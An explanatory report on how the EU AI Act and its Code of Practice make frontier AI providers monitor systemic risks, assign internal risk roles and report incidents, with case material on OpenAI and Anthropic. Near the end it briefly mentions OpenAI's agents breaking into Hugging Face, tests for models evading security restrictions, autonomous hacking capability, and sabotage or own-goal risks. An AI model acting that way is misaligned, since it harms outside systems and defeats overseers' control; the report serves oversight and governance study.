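# How general-purpose AI providers monitor systemic risks internally and report serious incidents

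## Who the duties fall on and where they come from

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different kinds of work. The EU AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, requires the companies that develop the most capable of these models to look for the large-scale dangers the models pose, limit those dangers, and report serious incidents to the authorities. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out in detail how companies can meet these duties. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with narrower reporting duties.

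The duties address the fact that outsiders know less about a model's failures than the company that runs it. The company holds the logs, test results and user complaints, so it usually sees a failure first, and nobody outside would hear of some failures unless it reported them. Even after an incident has made headlines, the authorities depend on the company for the details. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news outlet Rapporteur, reports that by late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The newsletter also summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on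 what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for instance about computing power and test results.

A company that starts collecting evidence only after an incident may find little left to collect. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition, explains in a recital that it requires records in advance because the relevant information is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company notices the incident. A company can report only what it has tracked, so monitoring and reporting are hard to separate.

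### Which models and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. The definition, as printed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

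Because a model's breadth is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a threshold based on computation. They count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. A model that can do little besides transcription or weather forecasting doesn't count, even if its training exceeded that figure. The Commission reads the duties as covering a general-purpose model's whole life from the start of pre-training, the first main stage of training, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises. The exception for research and prototyping is therefore narrower than it appears for models being developed for release. The wording is much less clear about models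 that a company uses only in its own work.

Incident reporting is part of a stricter tier of duties for providers of models with systemic risk. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, so a fault that small, weak chatbots share with the best models would not qualify, however common it was. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the companies and users who build on the model.

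The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The count is cumulative. It includes, for example, the computation used to generate synthetic training data, even data the company later discarded, but excludes failed experiments and evaluation runs. Under the guidelines, the estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent either way. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. It may argue, for instance with benchmark results, that its model poses no systemic risk, but the duties stay in effect while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, including after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

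So entry into the strictest tier depends, in the first instance, on a company's own arithmetic about its own training run.

The number of companies covered is uncertain. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. They named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of covered models. They thought the threshold may have been right when the Act passed, when only a handful of models exceeded it, but they cited estimates that hundreds would do so within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold, create a quick way to contest the presumption, and confine its enforcement to risks at the frontier of capabilities. The assumption of 5 to 15 providers informed the Code's level of detail but has no legal force.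 If the threshold stays the same while training runs grow, rules written for a few very large laboratories will also apply to many smaller companies. The Code partly addresses this by allowing simplified compliance for small and medium-sized firms.

The duties fall on the provider, which is usually the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company that has another firm build the model is still the provider if it releases the model itself. Uploading the model to a public repository does not make the repository's host the provider. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. Most businesses that fine-tune a model for their own customers will use far less than that. A company that does exceed the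 threshold takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties if the original model carries systemic risk. Developers who release their models under open-source licences are exempt from some of the Act's documentation rules, but not from the systemic-risk duties.

### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55(1) contains the core of the law for these companies. On top of the documentation and copyright rules that apply to every general-purpose model, a provider of a model with systemic risk must:

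- evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and document that testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate;
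- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

A serious incident is, roughly, an event involving AI that leads to one of the grave harms listed in Article 3(49). Article 55 sets no deadline in days, and it doesn't specify what a report must include or who inside the company is responsible for it. It also doesn't list monitoring after release separately, although a provider could hardly assess risks from a model's use or keep track of incidents without it.

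Article 55(3) places everything the authorities obtain, including trade secrets, under the Act's confidentiality rules. Reporting an incident to the AI Office therefore does not guarantee that the public, or anyone else, will learn of it.

### A binding Act and a voluntary Code

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, fills in the details in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs is still bound by the Act itself (Kroet, 2025).

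Article 55(2) offers three ways to show compliance. A provider may rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once such a standard exists, the provider may follow it. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Only the harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities start by assuming the provider complies. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect".

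The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that demonstrate compliance another way. They may also face lower fines. In return, the Commission checks whether they keep to what they signed.

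In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Safety and Security chapter will have no practical effect on many of the smaller companies unless they train a model that reaches the stricter tier. Elon Musk's company xAI is listed separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Kroet reported about 26 signatories in August 2025. The Commission has not published an explanation for the difference, and it cautions that new signatures can take time to appear.

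A company that hasn't signed the Code has the same four duties, but the guidelines also expect it to tell the AI Office how it intends to comply, for example through a gap analysis that compares its own measures with those in the Code. It should also expect more questions, especially about changes to its models. In practice, this makes the Code a standard even for companies that refused to sign it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers before the EU authorities, describes a similar attitude at the AI Office in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He writes that when the Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, it expected providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters some other way.

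### The Framework, the Model Report and the four named risks

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory's promises take shape in two documents. The Framework is the company's standing account of how it manages systemic risk across all its models. In it the company describes:

- the points in a model's life that trigger extra, lighter testing;
- the tiers of risk it recognises, and the safeguards it would need at each tier;
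- its estimate of when one of its models will exceed the highest tier that any has reached so far;
- whether and how outside parties, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

The Framework must also show who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

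A signatory must finalize its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. While a model is on the market, the signatory must review the Framework at least once a year, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that the Framework is inadequate.

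The company applies all this to each model in a Model Report, which it submits to the AI Office before release and updates as the risks change. The report covers the risks the company found, how it analysed them, the safeguards it put in place, the model's behaviour and the conclusions of external evaluators, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office therefore has a baseline for each model before any incident, at least for signatories, and can compare a later incident report with what the company predicted.

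Every signatory must examine four specified systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale or sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at important decision-makers.

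The list is a minimum. A signatory must also catalogue other possible risks and determine which of them its model poses. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on* (2026) names the same four dangers that providers must address and adds threats to fundamental rights, consistent with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which expressly mentions those rights.

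### When the rules apply, and what changed in 2026

The obligations arrived in stages.

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to newly released models |
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amending the Act, enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
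| 2 August 2027 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For a year, companies had a legal duty to report serious incidents, but the European Commission could not yet investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe that first year as one of informal collaboration with the AI Office's technical staff.

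The three models that the Code's chairs named as typical cases were already on the market in July 2025, so their providers have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. This grace period does not cover the companies' newer models.

The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain products with built-in AI, to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the duties for general-purpose models almost unchanged. It amends no article between Article 50 and Article 56, so the classification rules, the notification procedure and the four duties all stand as before. The law firm Steptoe likewise concluded that the regulation neither suspends nor defers them. The consolidated text, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, also keeps the 2027 deadline for older models.

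Two changes do affect these companies. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a formal legal instrument, and must instead publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, but the recital explaining the change uses the phrase "assessed as adequate", and the AI Office will presumably read the older wording that way. The regulation also widened the AI Office's exclusive authority over finished AI systems. With some exceptions, that authority now covers a system built on a general-purpose model whenever both come from the same company or corporate group. For a company such as OpenAI, one authority in Brussels therefore supervises both the model and most of the products the company builds on it.

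## How responsibility for systemic risk is divided inside a provider

Commitment 8 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, sets out the four roles that a Framework must assign. Signatories define the responsibilities (Measure 8.1), give the people who hold them adequate resources (Measure 8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). The main aim is to ensure that the people who build a model are not the only ones who judge how dangerous it is.

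### Four responsibilities, five levels

A signatory may divide the responsibilities to suit its structure and complexity. But if it follows a particular pattern, to the extent its models' risks require, it is presumed under the Code to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. The presumption covers only that measure, not compliance with the Act as a whole.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Pattern that earns the presumption | Lighter version for small firms |
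|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A specific board committee, or an independent body such as a council, holds it | One board member may hold most of it |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development hold it and delegate parts to operational managers | None |
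| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, watching how they manage risk, and conducting risk assessments | At least one executive holds it who does not also run research or product development | At least one executive has the task |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar holds it, with an audit team or equivalent and outside help as appropriate | The board itself reviews the processes periodically |

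The company divides these responsibilities among five levels: the board in its supervisory role (or another independent body), executives, operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external ones such as third-party auditors. The Code includes internal and external assurance providers only "if available". A company without an audit department can still satisfy the measure, but it would have to show an equivalent or do without the presumption.

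The executives who own systemic risks control the work that creates them and can change it, but they also gain most from a release. To balance this, the Code requires a second executive who monitors the risks and is not responsible for research or product development. A chief executive could hardly fill that post, since both functions ultimately report to the chief executive. The separation also matters after release, because ownership includes responding to serious incidents, so the executive whose model contributed to an incident will usually lead the response.

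For small and medium-sized companies and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the Code does not repeat the ban on combining monitoring with research or product development, so they appear free to give both jobs to one person. That is understandable in a company with few executives, but a model's danger depends on what it can do, and a small company can train a very capable model.

Under Measure 8.2, the company's management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risk. Computing power is needed because testing a large model thoroughly means running it many times, often on the same chips that researchers want for the next model. If the head of research controls those chips, that person also controls how much testing the risk officer can do. The Code requires the resources to be appropriate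 to the risks but sets no minimum for any of them.

### A worked example

Fennick, an invented company, plans to release a model on 15 June. Its board has a risk committee of non-executive directors, who take no part in running the company. The head of research owns the systemic risks, a chief risk officer monitors them, and an internal auditor reports to the board. On 1 June, in the last round of tests, the model breaks into a simulated company network without human help in six out of ten attempts, up from one for the previous version. Under Fennick's Framework, five or more successes put a model in a risk tier that requires stronger safeguards than Fennick has ready.

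The risk officer's team is responsible for measurement. It ran the test and is repeating it to rule out a fluke. Engineers from the research department help because they know how to get the best performance out of the model, and a poorly run test would understate the danger. Fennick had chosen the threshold before anyone knew the result because of the Code's deadline for settling the Framework. It could still change the threshold, but it would have to record how and why in a changelog.

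The head of research decides what to do, within limits set by the Code. It requires a full risk assessment before release, and if the risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says in its overview of the chapter that providers should release a model only once all systemic risks are at acceptable levels. The head of research has engineers build a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, and proposes keeping the launch date.

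The risk officer objects that the team has had two days to test the filter and has tried only simple requests. Measure 8.1 does not give the risk officer a veto, so the next step depends on the company's own rules. At Fennick, such disagreements go to the board's risk committee, which hears both executives and postpones the launch by three weeks. The AI Office can accept the Model Report up to 15 business days late if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report, but Fennick must still finish the assessment before it releases the model.

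The internal auditor checks afterwards. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, estimate that even a rapid, limited review takes six to eight weeks, so an audit could not have settled the dispute in time. The auditor could have examined the testing process months earlier. It can now compare the test logs with what the committee heard, and check whether the evaluators had enough computing power and whether the released model has the same filter that the team tested. The auditor reports the findings to the board. Fennick must also keep track of its key decisions on systemic risk so that it can show them to the AI Office on request.

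If the head of research is also the risk officer, the person who promised the launch date also decides how hard the evaluators try and whether two days of testing are enough. Nobody objects, so the committee never hears of a dispute. A larger company that combines these two roles loses the presumption.

If the risk officer also runs internal audit, the person who approved the test is later responsible for finding mistakes in it. Somebody would still object in June, and the launch might still be delayed. But if the simulated network was badly designed and real networks are much easier to break into, the failure would come later, when the risk officer has to audit their own decision. The Code does not expressly forbid combining the two roles. Gomez and colleagues note that banking supervisors have dealt with a similar problem by having staff wait through a cooling-off period before auditing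 controls they helped design.

The arrangement would also be weaker if the chief executive chaired the risk committee, because the risk officer would then be appealing to the person with overall responsibility for the launch. Measure 8.1 does not specify who chairs the committee.

### The three lines model

The Code's division of responsibility closely follows the "three lines" model (originally "three lines of defence"), which large companies, especially banks, use to divide risk management. The people who make and sell the products form the first line and manage the risks their work creates. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, which supports and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and gives the board an independent opinion of the other two. In the Code, ownership corresponds to the first line, support and monitoring to the second, and assurance to the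 third, while the board above them has oversight.

The origin of the three lines of defence model is unclear. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI describes theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control, and says it was probably first mentioned explicitly in 2003. It became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of respondents who had heard of the model said that their organisation followed it.

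Schuett then proposed who would fill each line at an AI company. Research leads and product managers would own the risks, with one senior executive ultimately responsible. A chief risk officer would lead the second line. The Code's conditions closely resemble this proposal, and even use the same phrase, "cascading responsibility structure", for how executives delegate to the managers below them. However, the Code allows more than one executive to have ownership, while Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility between several executives.

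Schuett's later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), argues that a board needs an auditor even when it has a risk officer, because non-executive directors work part-time and know mostly what the executives tell them. The risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the auditor tells the board how far it can trust that report, since the risk officer may have used a flawed method. Gomez and colleagues, who address Commitment 8 directly, add that an auditor can examine three things: the model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the way the company makes decisions. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they reveal least about whether the technical safeguards work. Audits of the model go out of date quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards.

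### Evidence from banking

The model spread without much evidence that it works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and there may never be a very good one, since nobody can randomly assign governance structures to large companies. Research on individual parts of the model is easier to find. In a survey of heads of internal audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited business units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though an audit can lower perceived risk simply by reassuring people.

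The best evidence in favour concerns risk officers. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) studied the 74 largest publicly listed US bank holding companies. It scored each bank on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, how often the board's risk committee met and whether the committee's members had banking experience. Banks that scored high in 2006 entered the financial crisis with less exposure to risky mortgage securities and had fewer bad loans during it.

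From 2000 to 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's score was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in its tail risk, measured by how badly its shares did on the stock market's worst days. Cautious banks might both take fewer risks and pay their risk officers well, so Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time and adjusted for its past risk levels. The result held, which makes it stronger evidence than a simple comparison between banks, though the study wasn't an experiment.

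*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that many banks appointed chief risk officers after regulators introduced policies to limit risk-taking, yet their holdings of new and untested derivatives then rose sharply. Pernell and colleagues argue that the officers encouraged this because they aimed to maximise returns for a given level of risk. According to the American Sociological Association's summary, officers came to regard the bank's safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money and used derivatives to raise risk to the permitted limit. Having a risk officer may also have made other managers less cautious.

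The two studies reach different conclusions about derivatives, but they measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli mainly examined the power of the risk officer and risk committee, while Pernell and colleagues examined what happened after banks created the post. A plausible reading is that the post alone does little good, and that much depends on the officer's power and goals. An AI company's risk officer could treat a risk tier as a budget to use up, as some bank officers apparently treated their limits.

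Even the favourable study has limited bearing on AI. It measured risk to a bank's share price, which shareholders and executives have their own reasons to care about, but much of the harm from a systemic AI risk would fall on people outside the company. Schuett also argues that AI companies differ from others in their focus on research and the breadth of the risks they create, so findings about other companies may not carry over.

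*The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) describes how internal controls failed at two banks. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel kept unauthorised positions for more than a year. Back-office and risk-control staff asked him about irregularities many times, but he gave untruthful answers and nobody challenged them forcefully enough. At UBS, internal auditors found weak controls at the desk that traded mortgage derivatives, but they took months to finish their report, and the delay proved critical. Both banks failed despite having people in the right posts. An AI company that releases a model every few months has even less time for a slow audit.

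Leaving a post empty is no safer. RMA's *Rising to the Risks of a Changed Industry*, a survey of bank risk officers, notes that one bank in the US regional banking crisis had gone without a chief risk officer for an extended period before it failed. A single case cannot show whether the vacancy contributed to the failure.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that companies will comply only on paper. The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the three lines had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in banks. Staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money, and much of the system became a box-ticking exercise. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies when attackers broke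 into its systems in 2017 through known vulnerabilities it had not patched.

Defenders of the model reply that these are failures of implementation. In *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), the financial-markets standards body FMSB calls the model "a force for good" but also lists what goes wrong with it. Schuett thinks companies should ask how to make the model effective rather than whether it is effective. This is fair, but it implies that the structure guarantees little, and the Code's presumption is based mostly on structure. A supervisor would learn more from how often a risk officer's objection had changed a decision than from an organisation chart. Still, even having the structure would be progress for most AI companies, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no central risk function at any of the 12 it assessed.

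Critics also worry that dividing responsibility lets everyone escape it. The Parliamentary Commission described senior bankers who claimed that no individual was to blame for a decision because everyone had been party to it. It called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence". At Fennick, the head of research could say that the risk officer had cleared the model, the risk officer could say that the committee had approved it, and the committee could say that it had relied on both of them.

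The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, which has an obvious interest in the matter, blamed blurred accountability and poor controls in its response to the Commission and welcomed a central role for internal audit in the reforms. The UK eventually made named people answerable through the senior managers regime, which emphasised individual responsibility for particular decisions, according to evidence before Parliament's Treasury Committee. NIESR's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, an assessment by an economic research institute, cautioned that the effect would depend on the exact standards and on whether the authorities could enforce them. Commitment 8 provides for clear responsibilities but attaches no personal penalty to them. An AI company could get part of the benefit by making one named executive responsible for each risk, as Schuett recommends.

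A third difficulty is that the risk officer depends on the chief executive. The Code bars the officer from running research or product development, but Measure 8.1 does not specify who sets the officer's pay or who can dismiss them. Arndorfer and Minto observed the same weakness in banks, where risk managers formally reported to the board but dealt with senior management day to day, and over time could come to share the risk-takers' views. The Basel Committee, an international body of banking supervisors, therefore calls in its guidelines for banks to have a risk officer with enough stature, independence and resources, and access to the board.

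A company can reduce this dependence by having the risk officer report directly to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive, as Schuett proposes, and by requiring the board's consent to a dismissal. US law went further for banks. According to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, the Dodd-Frank Act required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee that met at least quarterly under an independent chair, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer. Measure 8.1 doesn't set out such detailed requirements for committees.

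The internal auditor is supposed to be the board's other source of information, but Schuett warns that senior management can capture auditors too, through informal influence. Extra checks also cost money and slow decisions. The trade publication Risk.net reports in *The three lines of defence* that banks have revised the model almost constantly and that placing risk controllers among front-office staff was expensive. Schuett accepts that audits could delay a release by weeks or months, but argues that the delay can benefit the company as well as the public.

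Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line, made up of supervisors and external auditors who work closely with the internal auditors. They warned that people may behave differently, and not always better, once they know a regulator will see what they disclose. The AI Office could play a similar role for AI companies, since it receives their Frameworks and Model Reports and can ask for records of key decisions. But Commitment 8 creates no regular contact between the Office and a company's internal auditor, so if the board ignores the auditor's warning, the Office may not find out unless it asks.

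## The committees and officers that companies have set up

The largest AI companies had committees and officers for catastrophic risk before the Code called for them. The companies created these roles in voluntary safety policies, which became a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The roles therefore resemble the Code's four responsibilities but do not match them exactly.

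Who sits on these bodies matters more than it did a few years ago. Early policies tied specific safeguards to levels of capability, so in principle a test result determined what the company had to do next. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all relied to some extent on written arguments that a model was safe enough, and someone has to judge whether those arguments are sound.

### OpenAI

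OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, examines the evidence about a model and recommends safeguards. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's voluntary policy on severe risks, set out this arrangement in April 2025. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on a release, but the board can reverse it.

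In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company.

OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for regulators. It is both the framework that California's law requires and the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. Under it, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the California law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of the company's most capable models in the EU, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

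This fits awkwardly with how OpenAI makes decisions. The chief executive and the Foundation's committee can stop a release, but the board of an Irish subsidiary answers to the AI Office. As the legal provider, the subsidiary could presumably refuse to place a model on the EU market. In its public summary, OpenAI does not name the Irish directors or say whether they see the Safety Advisory Group's advice before a release. The directors and the Foundation's committee do see material changes to the Framework.

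Those who can propose changes to OpenAI's Framework include the Safety Advisory Group, the general counsel, the chief information security officer and the head of preparedness. OpenAI's legal department then decides which updates are needed. The company publishes the reasons for material changes within 30 days and reassesses the whole Framework at least once a year.

OpenAI's head of preparedness may no longer have much of a team. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, cites a Financial Times report of 17 August that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team, which evaluated whether the company's models could aid a biological or cyber attack. The team's work went to other groups, five months after OpenAI had hired the team's leader from Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a possible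 argument for the change, which is that people can end up filing warnings with a central risk team instead of acting on them.

That worry is reasonable, and evaluators who work beside the engineers may find problems sooner. But if the evaluators now report to the heads of research, OpenAI has weakened the separation between research and risk monitoring that the Code's pattern calls for.

Turnover also affects the executives responsible for risks, and assigning responsibility in writing is of limited use if those executives keep changing. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business and would have been an obvious candidate to take responsibility for product risks, stepped down in July 2026. Two other senior executives left or announced their departure in August.

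### The decision on Astra

OpenAI's classification of its model Astra shows how these bodies work together. In August 2026, the company warned that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework. After further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

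The classification means OpenAI has to make the safety decision earlier. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at the lower level, "High". It must also have them during development if the model is Critical, even if it never plans to release the model. OpenAI explained in a policy statement that it also made Astra pass an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before wider use inside the company.

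The evaluators prepare the evidence, which can include tests by human experts and outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and the Foundation's committee can delay the release. OpenAI then publishes a system card, which summarises the tests and safeguards, and sends the AI Office a Model Report. It also commits to documenting why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

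Its description of Astra closely matches Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework, so the AI Office will probably see the same classification.

Outsiders would find it hard to check such a decision, because OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not by a single score. In some cases it has treated a model as over the threshold as a precaution, because it could not rule this out. In Astra's case, its leaders also had to rely more on their own judgement because they were applying a policy that OpenAI had just criticised. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that OpenAI considered the original Preparedness Framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

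### Review stages and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. OpenAI had tightened its requirements after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the stages.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
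|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers, and investigation after the fact |

Before a model moves to the next stage, it has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The first move gives the model access to the internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, and its actions can directly affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. OpenAI therefore tests beforehand for particular failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model tends to behave.

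Before public release, the company runs more evaluations and, for its most advanced models, uses an automated system to attack the safeguards. Outside testers examine the most capable models. Staff also review the warnings that monitoring raised during internal use, so the release decision draws on evidence from that use as well as from laboratory tests.

The Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. This wording means a model could pass a review without the group checking the decision.

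Any OpenAI employee can nominate an incident for publication, and if people disagree about whether to disclose it, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This can conflict with the group's role in advising on releases, because some of those incidents will involve models it advised releasing. OpenAI's legal duty to report serious incidents doesn't depend on the group's view, but the public may never hear of a lesser failure if the group prefers not to publish it.

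OpenAI wants to support these reviews with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, state that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case.

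But OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In September it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. If the evidence falls short, the company is prepared to stop training or withhold a release. For now, the company writes the argument, sets the standard of proof and judges whether the argument meets it, whereas in aviation a regulator does much of the judging.

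### Anthropic

Anthropic's main policy is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4, the fifth in less than five months, took effect on 8 July 2026. A Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of making sure the company carries out the policy. According to AI Productivity, co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan took over the role in 2024 from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer.

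The chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic created to elect some of its directors, are above the officer. According to Anthropic's log of changes, version 3.2, from April 2026, gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must also brief it regularly.

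A decision about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how much depends on the officers' judgement. Version 2.2 of the policy, then in force, set a threshold called AI R&D-4. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

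Anthropic's evaluators had prepared the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions together, and had to inform the board and the Trust before going ahead. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying entirely on the subjective assessments. On 10 February it published an external version of the report for Opus 4.6.

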